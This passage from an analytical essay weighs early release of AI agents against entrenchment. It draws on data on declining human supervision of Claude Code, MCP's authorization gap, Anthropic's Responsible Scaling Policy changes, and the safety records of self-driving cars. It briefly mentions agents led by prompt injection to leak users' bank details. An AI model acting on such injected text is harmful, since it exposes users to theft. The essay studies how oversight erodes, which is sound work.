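Customers have built work around unsupervised operation too. Anthropic says Adobe uses agents in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. said, "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload." Anthropic chose these customers to advertise the product, but there is no reason to doubt the basic point. If that agent had needed approval every ten minutes, someone would have had to answer 42 requests during the night.

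Engineers at Adobe and Nuro still review the finished work in the morning. This kind of supervision often works well for code, which a firm can test before using. It would be much less useful for an agent that sends emails or moves money, because those actions would already have taken effect by morning.

In principle, all this is easy to reverse. A user can leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can disable it for a whole company. Garner Health, an American healthcare company, turned it on for all 550 employees and no longer relies on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands. Its administrators could undo the setting in a minute, but they would then have to rebuild the lists, and new employees may never have worked without auto mode.

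### Do people supervise less as they gain experience?

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions than new ones but interrupt more, which Anthropic interpreted as a change in how they supervise. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The other three common reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but people seem to interrupt mostly to get the work done properly, which makes the change in supervision less reassuring.

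The comparison between new and experienced users also overstates the effect of experience. People who dislike delegating to an agent are less likely to reach their 750th session, so the experienced group contains a larger share of people who were happy to delegate from the start. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to separate this from the effect of experience.

Other figures suggest that supervision has fallen partly because agents make fewer mistakes, which is a good reason for people to step in less. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

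But that explains only part of the change. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The figure rose smoothly, without the jumps at each Anthropic model release that better models should have caused. Anthropic suggested that users were building trust and attempting more ambitious work. It concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang.

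This is some of the best evidence for the critics. A company can test a model before releasing it, but if autonomy keeps growing between releases, no launch would prompt anyone to examine the change. The evidence is limited, however. The typical stretch of work lasted only about 45 seconds and hardly changed, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic thought this might be because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

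Outside data is scarce. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish, a company that sells tools for measuring engineers' productivity, found that people were active for less than a third of the time in 83% of the longest runs of Claude Code, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. But Jellyfish defined a run as ending when a person intervened, so long runs were almost bound to have little supervision. The data can't show whether individuals supervise less than they used to.

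Jellyfish also found that long runs with little supervision produced about eleven times as many net lines of code as closely supervised long runs. More code isn't necessarily better code, and people may supervise harder tasks more closely. Still, a manager who sees that figure will probably be reluctant to bring approvals back.

### The case that it can be undone

Supporters of early release can point out that companies and governments do withdraw AI products and models. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT within six months. In 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI stopped its own staff from using its long-running model until it had better safeguards. But each withdrawal applied to a particular product or model. OpenAI replaced Operator with a more capable agent, and by September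 Anthropic was offering a successor to Fable 5. Changing the model inside an agent is easier than changing how much people expect the agent to do alone.

Entrenched technologies are eventually replaced, but it can take a very long time. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s despite doctors' warnings, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

A better reply is that if companies had held agents back until models were much stronger, the first common standard would presumably still have had early gaps, and strong agents would have been using it. Or there might have been no common standard, and each firm would have rushed to write its own connections with its own approach to permissions. MCP went four months without an authorization framework, when few servers existed and the models were weak. David Soria Parra, who helped invent MCP at Anthropic, credited the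 2026 revision to the lessons of the previous 18 months. The maintainers also said that production use had led them to redesign the feature for long-running tasks.

This is a real advantage of starting early, but it comes from having a standard early, and companies could have started on one with a small group of partners. They also didn't need a public release to discover the authorization gap. Engineers had been using OAuth for more than a decade, and MCP's designers had noted in the first version that authorization was missing. They released MCP anyway because it was useful without authorization.

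### How to tell entrenchment from ordinary adoption

High usage of agents could mean that they work well or that they are entrenched. If people use agents because they work well, they should use them less, or more carefully, when the evidence turns bad, but if agents are entrenched, people will carry on as before because changing is too hard.

One way to find out is to compare how fast supervision falls with how fast agents improve. Suppose new users leave an agent unsupervised in 20% of sessions, and the same users later do so in 40%. If the error rate has halved, the number of serious errors in unsupervised sessions stays the same. If it has fallen by only a quarter, there are 50% more of these errors, and people's trust has grown faster than the agent's reliability. The companies have the usage data to measure supervision, but they would also need to count serious errors in ordinary use,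 which is harder than counting approvals.

To test Arthur's model, a company could randomly give some new customers an agent that asks before consequential actions and give others one that doesn't. After a year, it would let everyone choose between the two. If both groups choose alike, the starting point did not matter much. If people mostly keep what they were given, the default a company picks while its agents are weak will still shape behaviour when they are strong.

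Firms could run a drill in which they turn off unsupervised operation in one department for a week and record what stops. Getting through somewhat less work would be normal for a department that uses agents. But if nobody could update the company's prices because the people who knew how had moved to other jobs, the firm would have learned that it could no longer safely switch the agents off, which is better to find out before an emergency.

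From July 2027, MCP's policy allows its maintainers to remove the original connection and registration methods. If they do so on time, despite complaints from developers who still use those methods, that would be good evidence that a widely used standard can correct its early mistakes. Repeated postponements would support the critics, particularly if the maintainers also delayed the rule that clients must reject login replies with no identity.

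## Does it matter that other companies would release agents anyway?

The danger of entrenchment gives a company reason to hold an agent back only if doing so would slow entrenchment. Many people in the industry doubt that it would. They expect that a less careful company would release an agent instead, and that the careful company would lose customers and influence without making the public any safer.

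When Anthropic launched computer use, it justified the release by pointing to the weakness of its models, not to its rivals' plans. Company leaders have mostly cited rivals when discussing whether to pause work on much stronger models. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, one of its executives said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

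Supporters of early release can easily apply this argument to agents. It does not depend on mistakes doing little harm, or on lessons from weak agents carrying over to strong ones. But that also makes it riskier, because it can justify releasing an agent of any strength if someone else would release a worse one.

### What the argument needs

The argument depends on what rivals would do if the careful company waited. At least one rival must be close to releasing a similar agent, or the careful company exposes people to harm they would otherwise have avoided for a long time. The rival's agent must also be more dangerous, or people are no safer using the careful company's agent instead. Finally, the careful company's launch must not make the rival hurry.

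Suppose a rival will ship an agent in three months. The careful company's agent would do 2 units of harm a month if everyone used it, and the rival's would do 4. When both are available, each has half the customers and together they do 3 units of harm a month.

| What the careful company does | When the rival ships | Harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Never releases | After three months | 36 |
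| Releases on the same day as the rival | After three months | 27 |
| Goes first | After three months | 33 |
| Goes first, and the rival hurries | After one month | 35 |

Going first is slightly better than never releasing, because half of the rival's customers get a safer agent. Launching on the same day as the rival is better still, because nobody is exposed for the first three months. The argument therefore supports having a safer agent ready much more than it supports launching first.

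Even if going first won the careful company 80% of customers for the rest of the year, the harm would be 27.6 units, slightly more than if it launched on the same day as its rival. Going first could also lead the rival to copy better safeguards. But with the launch dates unchanged, the rival's harm would have to fall by more than a third, from 4 units a month to below about 2.7, for going first to be the best choice. If the rival were already just as careful, going first would increase the harm from 18 units to 24.

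These numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefits of agents to users. They also leave out what a company may gain by selling agents, such as money for safety research and a say when governments write rules. But a company that launches three months later can still get most of those gains.

### The order of the first releases

Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024. Google followed about seven weeks later, in December, with Project Mariner, which carries out tasks in the Chrome browser. OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025, three months after Anthropic's release.

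Rivals were close to releasing their own agents. In mid-November, The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI executives had told staff to expect Operator in January. Google planned a December launch for a Chrome assistant then called Project Jarvis and later named Mariner. Both companies released their agents in the months reported, although Google at first opened Mariner only to a small group of testers. Even if Anthropic had done nothing, people would still have had computer-using agents by early 2025.

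These reports appeared about three weeks after Anthropic's launch, so they are not evidence of what Google and OpenAI had planned before it. Neither company could have built such an agent from scratch in three weeks, but the launch could have led either one to move up its release date.

OpenAI reportedly delayed Operator because of prompt injection, even though two rivals had already announced agents. The delay does not seem to have hurt it much, since its agents had more than 35 million weekly users by September 2026. A company can survive a wait of a few months far more easily than a wait of a few years, but this is still evidence against the idea that companies that wait lose their place in the market.

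Companies were under pressure not to wait. Landymore's *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”* was sympathetic to OpenAI's caution but described its competitors as "zooming ahead". The launches also came close together. Google enabled its Gemini phone app to carry out tasks across several apps the day before OpenAI's Operator appeared, according to Platformer, and Perplexity released a phone assistant on the same day as Operator. When OpenAI showed Operator, Willison thought its interface looked very similar to Anthropic's demonstration from October. The companies may have copied one another, or they may have been working on the same idea at the same time.

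The argument is weakest on the question of whether rivals were less careful. According to Landymore, some OpenAI employees were taken aback by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude to releasing its agent, given that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk of prompt injection. OpenAI's staff had an obvious interest in criticising a competitor, and Anthropic's customers were developers, who could be expected to take more precautions than consumers. But Anthropic released its agent first and mostly gave advice, while OpenAI built more restrictions into its product.

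A company that launches second can defend its launch by citing an agent already on sale. A company that launches first has to show that a rival was about to launch, that the rival's agent would have been more dangerous, and that its own launch did not speed the rival up. It usually has to guess, since rivals keep their plans secret, and later companies can cite its launch to defend their own. Anthropic's launch is therefore hard to defend on the grounds that others would have released agents anyway, though its argument about weak models does not depend on that claim.

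Anthropic's best example of influencing its rivals is a policy it published, rather than a product it released. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, explains how it manages catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had done so, including those two. Governments deserve some of the credit, because they persuaded 16 companies to promise such policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Supporters of early release can reply that rivals paid attention to Anthropic partly because it sells some of the best models, but it already sold such models in 2023, when it had no computer-using agent.

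### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Anthropic used the argument about rivals most explicitly in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, the company had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise always had an exception, although people widely understood it as a promise to pause if necessary.

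*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI policy research institute GovAI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version also let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

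OpenAI adopted a similar policy in April 2025, when it said in its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its own requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rivals became part of the main plan. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 safeguards, from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It promised to delay a model only in certain situations:

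| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
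| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor has a comparable model and weaker safeguards | Nothing specific |

The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which could speed up AI research dramatically, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. The promises would not have affected the launch of computer use, and would not affect the launch of an ordinary agent today.

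Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each company acting alone has little power over their combined result. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

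In the announcement, Anthropic also gave other reasons. It had hoped that its danger thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

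Anthropic also thought that it might one day need safeguards that no single company could put in place. The research organisation RAND had judged a security standard designed to stop the world's most capable hackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

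### What critics said

Critics mostly accepted that competition was real but objected to how much Anthropic gave up. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarised the change as dropping the commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". He thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but thought it had broken promises people had relied on and made future coordination between companies and governments harder.

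In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz noted that the policy omits what he considered the most likely case, a strong competitor with worse safeguards. He presumed that Anthropic would then go ahead as long as it thought itself sufficiently better than that competitor. He also worried that the company would stop preparing for a pause and might be unable to pause when it needed to. Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead and whether its argument for safety is strong.

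If two companies with policies like this are nearly tied, neither has a significant lead and neither can be sure that the other's safeguards are strong, so neither has to delay. The promise to delay is weakest in a close race, which is when people need it most because companies are most likely to cut corners.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive. They argued that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have pushed others to act, while a critical report published alongside a release would not. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and use the exception when the time came.

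They concluded that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation than it had. Anyone using the argument about rivals should accept this, because otherwise a company can cite competition indefinitely while doing little to change it.

Anthropic has since clarified that the policy sets a minimum. Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations the policy does not list. These statements answer the charge that Anthropic had ruled out pausing, but they leave the decision entirely to the company.

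### Does it excuse a company that others would do the same?

Some people would reject the argument even if its predictions about rivals were right. The fact that somebody else would do something wrong does not by itself justify doing it. For example, a getaway driver cannot defend himself by proving that the gang had another driver waiting.

In a 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, someone without his scruples will take the job and do the research more zealously. Williams thought that a moral theory misses something important if it implies that George should obviously take the job, because people are specially responsible for what they themselves do.

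The reply is that the victims of a weapon do not care who designed it. If George would slow the research down by taking the job, refusing it protects his conscience but leaves other people in more danger. Likewise, people whose agents send their bank details to criminals would not be comforted to know that the most careful company had chosen not to release agents.

This reply is strong if the predictions hold, but for agents they partly failed, because the first company to release one did not have the strongest safeguards. The objection also has limits. Releasing an agent that sometimes orders the wrong dinner is not like making weapons, and someone who thinks the release was acceptable in itself does not need to justify it by pointing to rivals. The argument about rivals matters only when a release would otherwise be wrong, for instance because it puts strangers at serious risk without their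 agreement. In those cases, a company should want very good evidence about its rivals before relying on that argument.

Another difficulty arises when every company uses the same excuse. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, each firing a shot that would have killed him on its own. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each release an agent because the others are about to, each may be right that holding back alone would change little, but they may still be jointly responsible for the result. This reasoning is also based on consequences, but on those of the companies' actions taken together, so it supports an agreement to hold back.

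Comparison with rivals also sets a low standard, because the safest agent on the market could still be dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment".

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman agreed companies needed to pace themselves and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide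 slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily towards them. He argued that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how companies build it, including whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong", and is not a fixed probability. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

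The pause undermines the strongest version of the argument about rivals, that a company cannot realistically hold back alone. Anthropic has now held back, nine months after saying it could not commit to doing so unilaterally. OpenAI's pledge on evaluators also suggests that restraint by one company can influence another, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

But the calls for coordination also confirm part of the argument, since no company can slow the whole industry by itself. Whether a voluntary agreement would be enough depends on what the companies want. Suppose two companies would each score 3 if both slowed down, 1 if both raced, and 0 for slowing down alone. If racing alone scores 2, each prefers to slow down as long as the other does, and may only need reliable evidence that the other is keeping its word, which outside evaluators could provide.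 If racing alone scores 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so the agreement would need penalties, which in practice probably means a law. Competitors who agree to release less may also break antitrust law, which is another reason to involve governments.

Zuckerberg's position matters a good deal because Anthropic promised to match its competitors' caution only if it had strong evidence that every competitor with comparable models was being careful. If one company refuses to take part, that can free all the others from a promise like this.

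Anthropic's pause on the general release of new models also tests the argument, at least for models, because rivals have a chance to overtake Anthropic while its existing agents stay on sale. If rivals release stronger agents with weak safeguards and Anthropic's customers move to them, its leaders' worries will look justified. If rivals slow down as well, or customers mostly stay, a careful company can wait longer than Anthropic's executives suggested in February.

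## What does the public testing of driver-assistance and self-driving cars show?

Years before AI companies did, carmakers had to choose between holding back unfinished systems and learning from their use in public. They put unfinished autonomous systems on streets with people who had not agreed to share the road with them. This is the closest precedent for releasing AI agents early, and the evidence is better than it is for agents because companies and officials have counted the crashes.

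A car with driver assistance steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A self-driving car doesn't need a driver in the places and conditions its maker has approved. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of both.

### The case against waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND argued against waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. They compared selling the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), they tried 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them and in the near term in most.

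Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that their model does not predict anything. The user supplies assumptions, including how fast self-driving cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, and whether they make people travel more. The model then works out how many people would die each year with and without the cars. Ignoring changes in travel and in ordinary cars, the lives saved in a year are roughly

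$$M \times s \times h \times i$$

where $M$ is the total miles people travel, $s$ is the share that self-driving cars cover, $h$ is the human death rate per mile, and $i$ is how much safer the cars are. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars covered 10% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 330 lives a year. If they covered 80% and were 90% safer, they would save about 23,500.

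The slightly safer cars therefore save few lives themselves. Early release saves more lives in the model because adoption and improvement both start sooner. In one scenario, companies start selling the cars in 2020, the cars are about 90% safer by 2035, and they save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, companies wait until 2040 to sell nearly perfect cars. Those cars spread faster but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

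The gap depends on the cars improving mainly through wide use. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could do about as well if the cars improved quickly without wide use, but they thought this implausible. They also assumed that the first cars would already be safer than the drivers they replaced, so the RAND argument supports releasing something slightly better than what people already use. Nobody has shown that the first computer-using agents made fewer serious mistakes than people doing the same tasks, so the argument does not apply directly to them.

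Medical Xpress (2017) reported that Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative", partly because experts had not agreed on how to measure the cars' safety. Kalra accepted that there was no agreed test. She also thought public anger over one crash could halt the whole industry, so the best time to release the cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company, and said neither he nor the company had influenced the report.

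### How many miles are enough?

A year earlier, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), had worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is then $R = 1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, and the chance of getting through $n$ miles is $R^n$. To be 95% confident that the cars are no worse than people, a company needs a run without deaths so long that equally dangerous cars would manage it only 5% of the time:

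$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. If one person died along the way, the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles instead.

Proving that the cars are better than people takes much longer:

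| What the company wants to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The cars are no worse than people, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The cars are 20% safer than people | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The second row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. By the same formula, showing that the cars caused 10% fewer deaths would take about 51 billion miles. *The Enemy of Good* would let companies sell the cars once they were that much safer, but no company could prove beforehand that its cars had reached that level.

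Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies would also need other evidence, such as simulations, and that some uncertainty would remain. They suggested pilot studies before widespread use, and rules that regulators would revise as they learned more. Together, the two RAND studies support a monitored trial at least as well as a wide release.

### Tesla's customers as supervisors

Tesla chose the widest release. It has offered driver assistance called Autopilot since 2015, and in 2020 it began giving some customers a beta of a more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving. Drivers must supervise both.

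People watch a machine less closely when it usually works, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. This can cancel out improvements in the machine, or even make a better system more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a car needs its driver to step in once every 1,000 miles, and the driver does so 99% of the time. Over a million miles, the driver misses 10 of 1,000 dangerous moments. If the car improves so that it needs help only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver gets bored and steps in only 80% of the time, the driver misses 20 of 100 over the same distance, twice as many as before.

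NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 crashes at scenes with stopped emergency vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars because Autopilot did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but released a software update with clearer warnings and more checks on drivers. Four months later NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had also crashed.

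In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 Autopilot crash that killed a woman standing beside a parked car, and it awarded about $243 million against the company. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The next month, NHTSA escalated an investigation into whether Full Self-Driving detects when glare or dust blocks its cameras. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

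On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of a California freeway, past cones and flares, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators have not confirmed that the system was on. Tesla watches drivers' eyes with a cabin camera, but according to its manual the camera does not monitor drivers in poor light or when sunglasses hide their eyes.

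The repeated crashes at emergency scenes suggest that Tesla has not solved the problem of inattentive drivers, despite years of data from a very large number of customers. But none of this evidence shows that Tesla's systems are more dangerous than unassisted driving. The 3.2 million figure is the number of cars under investigation, and nine crashes could be many or few depending on how far people drove in poor visibility.

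Tesla now runs a driverless taxi service too. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that the taxis speed in active school zones. The article puts the fleet at about 1,000.

### Uber's and Cruise's tests on public roads

Uber used paid safety drivers, who might be expected to be more attentive than customers. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's cars after the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber then moved the cars to Arizona, which required no permit.

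On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not correctly predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

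The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after Uber had sold its self-driving unit.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permits to run cars in San Francisco with nobody inside. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

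A human driver might well have hit her too, but would probably not have driven on. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. It accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety and said Cruise had not initially disclosed the dragging. Cruise disputed part of this. Lawyers it hired found that staff had tried to play the full video for officials but had not pointed out the dragging.

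Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. Cruise badly damaged itself by hiding what it had learned, and the concealment was easier to prove because the law required it to report the crash.

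### Waymo's staged release

Waymo began as a project at Google, which once let employees use a driving system on the motorway while supervising it. Google found them using their phones and even falling asleep, so it decided to build cars that would not depend on a driver's attention.

From 2009 to 2015, Google's test cars drove only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with trained drivers ready to take over. Waymo then removed the safety drivers gradually, starting in a suburb of Phoenix. By early 2023, its cars had driven a million miles with only passengers aboard and had two collisions serious enough for a police report, according to Waymo (2023). At the national rate in *Driving to Safety*, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. Crash rates on Waymo's streets may differ from the national rate, so the comparison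 is weak evidence either way, and the first million miles provided almost no evidence about deaths.

The later evidence is much stronger. According to Waymo, a paper covering 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, or about 185 instead of about 1,025.

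These are the company's own comparisons, but Quartz (2026) noted that the research has passed peer review and that the crash data go to federal authorities. Quartz also reported analysts' complaint that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The 270 million miles are still just short of what RAND says is needed to draw conclusions about deaths, even if none had occurred. If every death counts, Waymo's record includes one from January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo and someone in another car died.

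Waymo (2026) reported 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, and its fleet of only a few thousand cars added about 50 million more by the end of June. At that pace, the fleet drives about 200 million miles a year, or one of every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. So the cars became much safer than human drivers without being widely used, which Kalra and Groves had thought implausible.

Supporters of early release can rightly reply that Waymo still had to learn on public roads and that its small fleet prevents few of the country's crashes. But a limited release was enough for learning, and preventing more crashes means spreading a proven benefit, which is a different reason for release.

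### When Waymo moved onto freeways

Waymo ran into new problems as it expanded. It began offering highway rides in November 2025 (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). The same month, California enlarged the area where Waymo's cars could operate (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). In May 2026 Waymo paused highway rides to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and said it expected "to resume these routes soon" (SFist, 2026). In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars that might drive past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

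By October the cars were on freeways again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises Waymo's filings, listed eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The California DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that none of these incidents caused a collision or injury.

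Waymo issued two separate recalls, one over how its cars handle closed lanes, a problem it had not yet fixed, and one over how they respond to hand signals from police. In May, one of its cars stopped for an officer directing traffic, lost sight of the officer, drove on and hit another vehicle. Each recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

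Waymo's cars have also passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and the company updated its software in late 2025 to fix this. NHTSA began investigating the update in November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that schools in Austin had documented 19 violations, one while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had received no citations since March. The NTSB is separately investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

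Waymo has a very good overall record, but it was slow to fix several faults. Even if a company's system is safer than human drivers on average, the company can still extend its use too quickly.

### What regulators could do

NHTSA has been able to order recalls since 1966, though companies usually recall cars before it orders them to. California has required permits for self-driving tests since 2014. But NHTSA did not require companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance until June 2021, about six years after Autopilot appeared and three years after Herzberg's death.

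California makes manufacturers test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy their cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Ordinary cars have to cover 50,000 miles at each stage. At the national rate, a human driver has only about a 9% chance of a reported crash in that distance, so the state can identify only a very bad system this way. Its power to restrict or withdraw a permit later is more useful. Under the 2026 rules, companies also have to report more data and keep their cars out of emergency zones that officials close, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

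None of these requirements applied to Anthropic's or OpenAI's first computer-using agents. By late 2026, governments had a few of the same powers over AI:

| Power | Cars in the United States | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | Crashes, including many minor ones | Some very serious incidents, in California and the EU |
| Permission before release | Permits in California and some other states | No general requirement |
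| Withdrawal | States can suspend permits, and NHTSA can order recalls | The EU can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model |

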